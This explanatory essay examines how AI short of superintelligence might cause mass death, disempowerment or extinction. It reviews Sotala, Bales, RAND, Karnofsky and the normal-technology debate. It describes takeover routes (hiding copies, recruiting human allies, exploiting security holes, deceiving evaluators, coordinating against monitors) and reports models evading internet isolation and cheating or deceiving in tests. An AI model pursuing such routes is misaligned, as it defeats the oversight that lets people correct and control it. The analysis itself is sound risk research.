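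But a weak AI also has strong reasons to avoid mass destruction. It depends on human workers, whom it can't replace, to supply its electricity and repair its computers. Sotala himself compares firearms, which an attacker can aim, with pandemics, which threaten everyone, and argues that attacks on the economy endanger the AI's own resources. An AI could risk more destruction if machines already did most of the work or if it could rebuild what it had destroyed, but rebuilding takes considerable ability. The first attempts by weak systems might therefore be quiet, such as stealing money or copying themselves to other computers, and failure at those wouldn't kill millions of people.

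For a failed attempt to be catastrophic, an AI would need to be strong enough to do enormous harm, too weak to succeed, and willing to risk destroying things it depends on. A system that expected to be shut down within days might meet the last condition, since it would have little to lose. So might one that tried extortion and then carried out its threat. Sotala thinks that an AI without any prospect of world domination might try extortion if nobody could trace it, or if it ran an organisation that others couldn't attack without great harm to bystanders. Bad judgement could also lead an AI to make an attempt that fails. The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that today's systems are very good at some tasks and very poor at others, so one could overestimate its abilities or misunderstand an important obstacle. These possibilities are reasons to take the scenario seriously, but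 nobody has good evidence of how often the necessary conditions would occur together.

### Disempowerment takes more than mass killing

Killing ten million people and permanently taking power from eight billion are very different tasks. The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the second one more closely than most. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and care nothing for human flourishing, and asks whether people would then lose power. He distinguishes three ways in which they might:

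- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach has power over the players too, but they consent to it and benefit from it, so the coach doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social connections.
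- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. People could be quite comfortable while this happened. In one of Bales's cases, they keep most of Earth and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

None of these follows simply from AI becoming powerful. Illegitimate power over someone always comes at that person's expense, but the power to get things done need not come at anyone's expense. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and influential, and patients benefit too. Bales therefore looks for reasons why the power to get things done would lead to power over people, or would harm them in some other way.

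An AI system might control people to use their labour or to stop them switching it off. This requires what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A system below the zone is too weak to control people, while one above it has no need to, because it has little to gain from their work and little to fear from their resistance. AI development might pass through this zone, or any system able to control people might already be able to do without them. Even inside the zone, force may not be the best method. People would fight back using the AI systems they still controlled, and an AI might get more from trade, much as countries often do better by buying from their neighbours than by invading them.

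The other reason is competition for resources. The zone has no upper limit here, because an AI that wants all the land and energy will take them whether or not people are useful or threatening. But it would leave people without the means to live only if it wanted nearly everything and was able to seize it. Bales contrasts a trading program that has to advise on one transaction within the next minute with one that has to make as much money as possible, forever. The first has no use for the world's resources. He thinks it is an open question whether future systems will have aims like the second's.

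Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that existing arguments for expecting such AI are speculative. This supports the sceptics. A system that could start a deadly epidemic might still be nowhere near able to govern the survivors, so evidence of the first ability is not evidence of the second.

Bales sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest aims might together deprive people of resources or influence, and his paper doesn't cover passive loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that passive loss of control could permanently disempower people without an initial disaster. No single system would have to overpower anyone, so each might need only ordinary abilities. But people would also have to be unable to reverse the process. Delegation alone doesn't show that, since a company that dislikes its accounting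 software can usually buy another.

### Extinction takes more still

Extinction needs an even longer explanation, because a few thousand survivors would prevent it. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that human extinction would require events that either were very improbable in the past or have never happened.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) analyses whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. The report comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

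Nuclear war did not meet the test, because humans are too numerous and too widely scattered. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Ordinary climate change did not meet it either, since people could move towards the poles. An AI could make the planet uninhabitable with far more potent greenhouse gases, but it would have to organise industrial-scale production and hide it from international monitoring. The team also judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and communities that had isolated themselves would have to be found and killed in some other way.

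RAND drew up four requirements from these cases. The AI must have extinction as an objective. It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It must persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing. And it must be able to operate without human support, because it would have to kill the survivors after society had collapsed. Vermeer says that an AI without all four would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

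The RAND study is good evidence that extinction is much harder to cause than most people who mention it in passing seem to think, but it is almost no evidence about lesser catastrophes, which the team deliberately left out. The nuclear war that RAND rejects as an extinction threat would still kill far more than ten million people, and the AI that started it would not need to want extinction or be able to survive without power stations. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND itself expected that an AI could cause considerable devastation if it had been programmed to do so and had access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

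A small change in the definition can also change which events count. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers events that kill all or almost all humans. A disease that left 800,000 survivors would belong in this taxonomy, but RAND would count it as a failed attempt at extinction. The paper is written for people who hear warnings about extinction and ask "But how?" It sorts the answers into five categories, so that every event it covers falls into at least one. This helps people planning defences avoid overlooking a route, but the taxonomy does not estimate how likely each route is or how capable an AI would have to be to take it. Because an event can belong to more than one category, adding up the risks of the five would count some events more than once.

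The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to make the public aware of such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND put events in the wrong order, because an AI would first take control and only then kill people. Past genocides show that whoever controls a population can destroy it with simple technology. An AI that had taken control would probably keep it, so it could take as long as it needed.

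If the AI had permanent control, this objection would be right, and the scattered survivors who limit RAND's scenarios would make little difference. But the objection only helps to show that a very capable AI could cause extinction. It makes extinction no easier for a weaker AI, which would have to end all effective resistance before killing everyone, and Bales's work suggests how much ability that would take.

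### Would early failures serve as a warning?

If weak systems are likely to act too soon, people should see some failed attempts before a strong system succeeds. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, an essay named after a video-game player famous for charging into battle before his team was ready, presents this as a reason for optimism. It argues that at least some highly capable AI systems will be faulty, as existing systems and many very intelligent people are. If AI turns out to be hostile, the essay argues, the foolish systems will attack first, and their failures will put people on guard and ruin the plans of cleverer systems.

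The features that make a weak AI dangerous in the timing argument, above all its incentive to act before it is replaced, also make it likely to reveal its misalignment. People who use the argument to show that weak systems might attack should therefore expect warnings as well.

How much the warnings would help depends on how people responded to them. Suppose twenty systems each make an attempt with a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent and nobody learns from the failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If people respond to each failure by halving the next system's chance of success, that figure never rises above about 10%, however many systems try.

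A failed first takeover attempt that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe by Sotala's definition, even if it served as a warning and people responded to it perfectly. So the essay is more reassuring about extinction and permanent disempowerment than about mass death.

A second reply is that people may not recognise a warning when they get one. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who was reacting to the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Gwern argued that people infer warning shots rather than observe them, and that what one person calls a warning another calls a minor, easily fixed bug. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that there have already been plenty of warning signs, such as AI systems that cheated or deceived people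 in tests, and that future ones are unlikely to be clear. This argument is more convincing for small incidents than for large ones. An AI that openly seized a power station would be hard to dismiss as a bug, although people might still disagree about whether it had acted on its own aims or on a criminal's instructions.

It is also unclear whether governments would respond well to a warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes several criteria for a useful warning, including that it is likely to happen and that it comes early enough for people to react. After applying them to AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, it concludes that quite plausibly no warning will lead to an appropriate response. Another comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who complains that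 a large part of the American public turned against vaccines after COVID-19. That is a fair example of people learning the wrong lesson from a disaster. But companies also responded to the pandemic by developing vaccines in under a year, so it hardly shows that people can't respond to a disaster at all.

Finally, the systems that reveal themselves may not be the ones that matter most. In the earlier example, a system with a 50% chance of replacement does better by waiting, and until it acts it looks the same as a safe system. Early failures by impatient systems don't identify the patient ones, but they could still help if people responded to the first failure by tightening control over every AI system, including those that had never caused trouble. That would mean restricting profitable products because a different product, perhaps from another company, had failed.

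## Could many AIs of human ability overpower human institutions?

An AI system that could never overpower a government alone might have millions of copies, because software is cheap to copy once it is developed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known argument of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through numbers and resources, so the danger does not depend on superintelligence. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

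Karnofsky assumes that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and argues that these systems could succeed. He leaves the reason people keep building them for another essay. In his scenario, companies run enormous numbers of copies because it is profitable. The copies earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. They then obtain a site safe from shutdown, and from there they build weapons or take control of other people's.

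### How many copies could there be?

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. If training takes $C$ operations and each copy needs $c$ operations per second, the same amount of computing can run $N$ copies for a time $t$, where

$$N = \frac{C}{c\,t}.$$

Karnofsky assumes $10^{30}$ operations for training and $10^{14}$ per second for each copy. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so

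$$N = \frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{8},$$

or a little over 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the United States armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky took both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and his footnotes show that he adjusted them to fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, though this is well within its range of error. Using the central estimate instead would reduce his result to about 30 million copies. His figure for training is ten times the report's forecast of the computing available in 2036. He says the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his, presumably because they imply a much larger training run at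 a later date.

Many recent AI systems reason at length before they answer, which takes more computing. If each copy needed 100 times as much as Karnofsky assumes, there would be about 3 million copies. They would still outnumber the American armed forces, but would make up only 0.06% of the world's working-age population. But a developer keeps its computers after training. The formula implies a year-long run. If training took three months instead, the same computers could run four times as many copies at once, and could keep running them.

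A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* doubted Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies and checked it another way. Using as much computing to run a language model as to train it produces roughly as much text as the model was trained on, within a factor of ten. The commenter largely came round to Karnofsky's view, since another internet's worth of human-quality text would be a very big deal. But this method can give a much smaller number of copies. If a system trains on 30 trillion words and each copy writes ten words a second nonstop, the same computing would run only about 100,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate therefore depends on training taking vastly more computing than running, and nobody knows what that ratio will be for human-level AI.

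Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, includes a count of agents actually running. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the main figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Karnofsky's estimate is about 10,000 times that count, and the estimate that allows for long reasoning is about 100 times that count.

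These ratios don't show how far away his scenario is. The 30,000 agents are the ones Anthropic chose to run on one platform, not the most its computers could support, and they exclude its customers' agents. They also fall short of what Karnofsky has in mind, since Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. But the value of the company's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That growth makes a hundredfold increase in the number of agents easier to believe, although it is not a count of agents.

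### What would the copies be able to do?

Adding more copies of an AI does not increase output proportionally while people supervise them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents worked six times as many hours as employees by August. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In interactive sessions, Claude spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, so doubling the number of agents might mostly double the number waiting.

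AI systems that had stopped obeying people would not wait for approval, so this limit would disappear. But the people who slow agents down also correct them, and rebellious AIs would have to find their own mistakes. Some evidence suggests that groups of agents can do this on a well-defined problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked on a problem in AI safety research, ran their own tests and shared findings in a forum. They closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used 800 hours in total, probably about ten times as many as the two people. Success in the experiment was also measured by a single number, whereas AIs trying to overthrow a government would have no such score and could not try again after a failure.

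Making money would also be harder for a large population than for one AI. Karnofsky suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a software engineer or a trader in financial markets. But if 300 million new traders looked for the same mispriced shares, most would find nothing. The forum post *How dangerous is human-level AI?* similarly argues that a human-level AI would struggle to earn more than average because other systems like it would already have taken the new opportunities. The copies could still become rich as a group by doing useful work for customers, as a country of 300 million skilled people would, but their owners would expect to keep the money.

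Karnofsky also expects AI systems to do research that lets more copies run on the same hardware. There is some sign of such feedback. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, though AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

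### Bodies, buildings and electricity

Karnofsky responds to the objection that AI systems have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and pay for what they need. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry about those people, but they differ from AI systems in that nobody on Earth could switch them off.

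Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would hinder the AIs, but doubts that it would stop them. Human allies, recruited with promises, threats or money, could rent servers in their own names. AIs might also exploit security holes in a company's servers to work for themselves while appearing to work for the company. He thinks a relatively modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs, perhaps underground or split between several sites.

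The electricity required makes a secret headquarters doubtful for the largest populations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies bought from 2023, performs at best about $10^{15}$ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need about 32 million of these chips and 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors, before any cooling. Even with chips ten times as efficient, they would need the output of about two reactors. With the same computing per copy, a million copies on H100s would need only about 70 megawatts, and their site could pass for an ordinary data centre. If each copy needed 100 times more computing, a million copies would need 7 gigawatts. So a secret headquarters is plausible for a small part of the population he describes, but most copies would have to stay on computers that people could find and disconnect.

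One commenter under the LessWrong copy estimates that replacing the human workers the AIs depend on would take many thousands of humanoid robots, and perhaps a million, to run power plants, drive lorries and build more robots. Another replies that the AIs could use existing chips and scrap metal for decades before they needed mines and chip factories. That would help with the supply of chips, but the AIs would still need electricity every day and a way to replace transformers that fail.

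Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes enslavement, so people could go on doing the work. The AIs would then depend on millions of workers with strong reason to sabotage them. Human regimes have survived with such workforces, so this isn't impossible, but those regimes had guards who could physically control the workers. Until robots can do most physical work, the AIs would need a great deal of willing human help.

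### Common aims and common errors

If many companies and governments have AI, the systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power would not help if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to work together against them, since only the total strength of each side would then matter. He is right about that case, but his answer assumes that the AIs would work together, which people who raise the objection deny.

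Several commenters under the LessWrong copy challenged Karnofsky on this. One expected companies to use AI to oversee their AI, and pointed out that any channel AIs used to conspire could also be used to catch them. If they plotted by email, for example, an investigator could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that nobody should take such effective oversight for granted, and that whether AIs would team up was outside the scope of his essay. He added that he would feel "extremely nervous" if people were safe only because the AIs that wanted to defeat them had different goals and so would not coordinate. His worry seems fair, since human factions that detest each other have often fought on the same side.

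Copies of one AI would not automatically share an aim, though one commenter suggests treating a million copies as a single AI. Identical minds can want incompatible things. If you copied an ambitious politician, both copies would want to be president, and only one could be. Copies of an AI that wanted to complete its own task, or to preserve itself, would be in the same position. Copies would share an aim if it concerned the state of the world and not themselves, such as making as many paperclips as possible, no matter who made them, and they would then have an advantage that no human organisation has. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* imagines an army that need not fear mutiny and a company whose employees never leave for higher pay, and suggests that even a few such loyal copies in critical positions could have a large effect.

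Copies may also share their errors. Suppose three AI systems are each right about a certain kind of decision 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right 97.2% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the vote would be right 90% of the time, however many systems voted. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they see different information and their answers vary partly by chance.

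Shared errors would hurt an AI rebellion, since a trick that fooled one copy might fool them all. They would also hurt people if AI systems supervised other AI systems. At Anthropic, according to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action an agent takes. Each week, another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. If the reviewer had the same blind spots as the agents, the most important cases might not be among those 50. Shared errors could also cause great harm without any common aim. If banks, hospitals and power companies all used copies of one system, and it misread the same unusual situation everywhere, they could all fail at once.

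One commenter under the LessWrong copy calls human-level AIs a population of slaves and says that slave revolts have historically failed. Nearly all did, but the revolt that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791 led to an independent Haiti in 1804. The enslaved people there outnumbered the free population several times over, which is the situation Karnofsky worries about. But they also had bodies and weapons, and their island was far from France.

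### Would people see it coming?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but doubts that people could stop a rebellion early. In civil wars and revolutions, he says, people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to coordinate and win. AI systems that understood this would mostly behave well while their numbers grew. A few would get caught stealing or lying, but people would keep using AI.

But governments also prepare for civil wars, and a critic commenting on the LessWrong copy objects that warnings prompt people to defend themselves or strike first. People can limit how many agents run without supervision even if they don't know when a rebellion will happen. It is unclear whether they would, and reactions in 2026 were mixed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the company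 Hugging Face, and that several heads of AI companies called for slower development. President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax".

Later that year the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed limits that companies could adopt individually. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes OpenAI's proposal that each company promise not to cross a given limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. One suggested measure was how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Such a limit would restrict each model's ability but not the number of copies, which matters more in Karnofsky's scenario. Companies would be free to abandon these limits, but the proposals show that people need not wait for an open revolt before reacting.

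### Would AIs at rough parity make a deal?

People seldom try to take over the world, partly because they would probably fail and partly because living with others on agreed terms is better than a ruinous fight. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* considers whether an AI of similar strength might cooperate for the same reasons.

Suppose AIs and people are equally likely to win a war, and the war would destroy 40% of everything they both value. Each side has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 60%, so fighting would get each side 30% of the original total on average. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 30% is better for both than fighting. This holds even if the AIs care nothing for people, provided they would be satisfied with a share.

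The post describes several obstacles to such a deal. An AI that proposed one would reveal that it had considered rebelling, so people might switch it off at once. People couldn't inspect the AI well enough to be sure it would keep its word, and it couldn't inspect people at all. Humans often enforce agreements by dealing with each other repeatedly, but this works only if neither side becomes able to win outright in the meantime.

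That last difficulty is the most serious. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90% by next year, people could expect only 6% of the original total from a war then, compared with 30% from a war now. The AIs could then demand nearly everything, so people who foresaw this might prefer to fight now or switch the AIs off while they could. A deal therefore needs something that stops the stronger side from reopening it, such as a limit on the number of AI copies, with compliance that both sides can verify. Karnofsky says it would be nice to find a compromise that respected AIs' rights, if they have any, but he doesn't expect one from AIs that could defeat humanity entirely.

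His own scenario includes a stage when a deal might be possible. Before the AIs at the headquarters can win, they become dangerous enough that people hesitate to attack them, as people hesitate to attack many small countries today. Both sides would then have something to lose. But if the AIs were still hiding, nobody would know there was anyone to bargain with.

### Is a large enough group of ordinary AIs superhuman?

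Karnofsky does not assume that any single AI thinks better than the best people. For the defeat of all humanity, he instead assumes that the copies as a group are stronger than every human institution that opposes them. If the copies together can defeat a state, it seems odd to say that his argument does not require superhuman AI. A large enough population of them might count as what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

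A population of AIs could be superhuman in power without being a superintelligence, just as a large army can defeat a small one even if its soldiers and generals are no better. To count as a collective superintelligence, the AIs would also have to excel at work that is hard to divide, where greater numbers don't always help. A thousand average chess players voting on each move, for example, would probably still lose to Magnus Carlsen.

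Karnofsky's argument attributes the power to defeat humanity to a group of AIs rather than to any single one, which changes what a critic has to show. Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth in intelligence leave the argument mostly intact, because it relies on more copies, not smarter ones. A stronger objection would be that the copies could not coordinate or get enough electricity. But someone who doesn't believe in superintelligence because they think no AI could ever outmatch the world's governments has equal reason to reject Karnofsky's conclusion. A much weaker group could cause a catastrophe short of total defeat.

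People estimating the risk should decide in advance how to classify this scenario. If "superintelligence" includes groups, a population of copies that qualifies raises the probability that superintelligence will exist. If the word covers only single systems, the same population raises the probability of catastrophe without superintelligence. The total risk is the same under either definition, as long as the same one is used throughout. Someone who uses the broad definition to estimate the danger without superintelligence, and the narrow one to estimate whether superintelligence will exist, leaves the scenario out of both estimates.

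## Does greater capability bring power over institutions?

The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would have to turn their skills into money, buildings and weapons while people tried to stop them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI systems would manage much of this, however skilled they became. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

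Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their ancestors before farming, yet they can change the planet's climate. The difference comes from knowledge, tools and large organisations, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They also consider "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, incoherent, because nobody has a single scale for comparing the intelligence of different species, let alone machines.

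A new accountant may understand a company's finances better than its owner, but she can't sign its cheques until the owner lets her. She will probably get that authority sooner if she is good at her job. So capability isn't the same as power, but it is one of the main reasons people give someone power, and they may give AI power for the same reason.

### Where to break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about AI as a causal chain in which growing capability gives AI systems growing power, which leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so people have to break the chain either between capability and power or between power and loss of control.

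Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable AI from gaining dangerous power. They therefore work on alignment, so that a powerful AI would not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, describes the first side as treating capability and power as nearly synonymous, and the second as looking for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

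If "power" means that an AI system gains enough power to cause a catastrophe, the risk from this chain is

$$P(\text{loss of control}) = P(\text{power}) \times P(\text{loss of control} \mid \text{power}).$$

If both factors are 20%, the risk is 4%, and cutting either factor to 2% lowers the risk to 0.4%. The choice between them therefore depends on which is easier to reduce.

The two factors may also have a common cause. A misaligned system that behaved well to win trust would gain power because people had misjudged it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations give a system important tasks only after it has done minor ones well. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

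That works against a clumsy system, but a deceptive one would pass the early tests. They treat deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. These methods help, but a good record is weak evidence about a system that can build one deliberately. Embezzlers often get access to money because their records are clean, so sensible banks audit even the employees they trust.

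### What would hold a capable AI back?

Auditing is one of many controls that Narayanan and Kapoor place between the extremes of leaving safety decisions to the AI and having a person approve everything it does. They have little faith in human approval of every action, because the person either approves actions without checking them properly or loses business to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from older kinds of engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", for example, each system gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, as stock exchanges now stop trading after a sudden fall. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have a simple and reliable AI system oversee a more capable one.

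They also expect slow adoption to help. Factories had electric dynamos for nearly 40 years before electricity clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals have reason to be slow too. A tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Institutions that can see failures like this are unlikely to give AI much authority quickly.

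Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say that experiments in which people give a small sum to charity don't test the second prediction, since people often donate anyway. That is a reasonable complaint, but an AI seeking power could get a lot of help by paying people, which doesn't require persuading them to act against their interests.

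### Would people with AI tools keep up?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They distinguish AI that does short, well-defined tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, from AI that pursues its own goals over years. In stories about takeover, the second kind usually outwits people with a deep plan. Barak and Edelman argue that the world is too chaotic for very long plans to work much better than shorter ones. People could therefore set the long-term goals themselves, use AI for the short tasks, and perhaps match an AI that planned everything on its own.

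A captain crossing an ocean in changeable weather gains little from a brilliant plan for the twentieth day, but can correct the course every morning with a good forecast for the next day. Chess rewards looking far ahead partly because the rules never change and both players can see the whole board. Few struggles over companies or governments have these features, so planning far ahead probably helps less in them.

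But the argument assumes that people will keep using AI mainly for short tasks. Companies already run agents by the tens of thousands and have good commercial reasons to give them longer tasks. People are also slow, so if an attack on a computer network took minutes, a defender who set a new goal each morning would be too late. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few tasks need superhuman speed, and that people can build narrow automatic tools for those that do, as they have for controlling nuclear reactors.

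Both pairs of writers compare AI with people who also have AI. If danger depends on defences, as Sotala argues, then the harm an AI can do depends much more on what AI its rivals and defenders have than on whether it is "superhuman". A system far better than any unaided person at breaking into computers might do little harm if every bank and power company had an equally good one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to measure the balance between attack and defence in each field. They expect AI often to favour defenders in computer security, because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers discover them.

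However, the relative view makes the speed of progress more important than they allow. They say that how fast AI methods improve is not directly relevant to AI's effects on society, because those effects depend on adoption. Suppose the number of software flaws the best AI systems can find doubles every four months, and a hospital gets each new system six months after an attacker does. The attacker's system then finds about 2.8 times as many flaws as the hospital's. If the doubling took two years, the ratio would be only about 1.2. Slow adoption, which they find reassuring, widens this gap because the slow adopters are mostly careful institutions. Criminals do not need a committee's approval to use a new system, and neither would an AI system that was already out of control.

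The claim that people with AI can match AI depends partly on alignment, or on very good control, because AI systems might side with one another, as Karnofsky worries.

### The reply from AI Futures

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to make most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections irrelevant. The group also disputes six of their theses, four of which concern power.

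The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of AI adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. There is still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. Another study found that the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group's scenario needs only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. The American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025.

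These figures show that AI use can spread fast, but using AI is different from giving it authority. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still signs the prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The point about armed forces is stronger, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

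They say progress is limited because AI has to learn many important tasks from real experience, which is slow wherever mistakes are serious. Self-driving cars, for example, took over two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the delay reflects how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, and that could improve. This is a good answer for driving, but it is less convincing for knowledge that nobody has yet, such as whether a new drug causes harm after ten years.

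The group adds that AI companies with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. But the two sides disagree about whether AI would have that power over institutions, so this claim assumes what it needs to show. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on advanced AI treat it like the alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, and expect it to dissolve human institutions. The complaint seems fair here, because an agency might keep a rule for reasons that a better argument can't remove, such as the rule protecting a group of voters.

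The AI Futures Project is more persuasive when it argues that "superintelligence" is a meaningful term. It borrows a joke from a 2017 paper that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person, even though a long thin snake is hard to compare with one. Similarly, a sufficiently capable AI could be plainly more intelligent than people even if nobody could rank Mozart and Einstein. The group also sees no reason to think humans are near the limit of what is possible in forecasting or persuasion, since each generation's best performers have often been surpassed.

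Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say the reply treats human ability as biological, while they mean what people can do with tools, which increases as AI improves. This answers the point about evolution but leaves open how much the people contribute. They concede that in chess a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. If engineering and military planning became like chess, people working with AI would in practice only approve what it proposed.

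The remaining disagreement is about whether an AI can be controlled without being aligned. The AI Futures Project quotes the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that a good password will protect you from any adversary except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, against which nothing will. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security but still have to worry that their own employees might be spies. An AI system working inside an organisation would be more like an employee than like someone sending scam emails.

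The comparison is a good reason not to rely on control alone against an extremely capable AI. But intelligence agencies don't rely on loyalty alone. They also limit what each employee can see. The AI Futures Project accepts that control is invaluable while AI is close to the human level, because it gives people time to find better solutions. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest about AI near the human level, which matters most to anyone who doubts superintelligence.

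In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that control without alignment doesn't even seem particularly hard. In June 2026 they still said their newsletter analysed AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from the same year, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but the hacking of Hugging Face in July was a better test of their claim about control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

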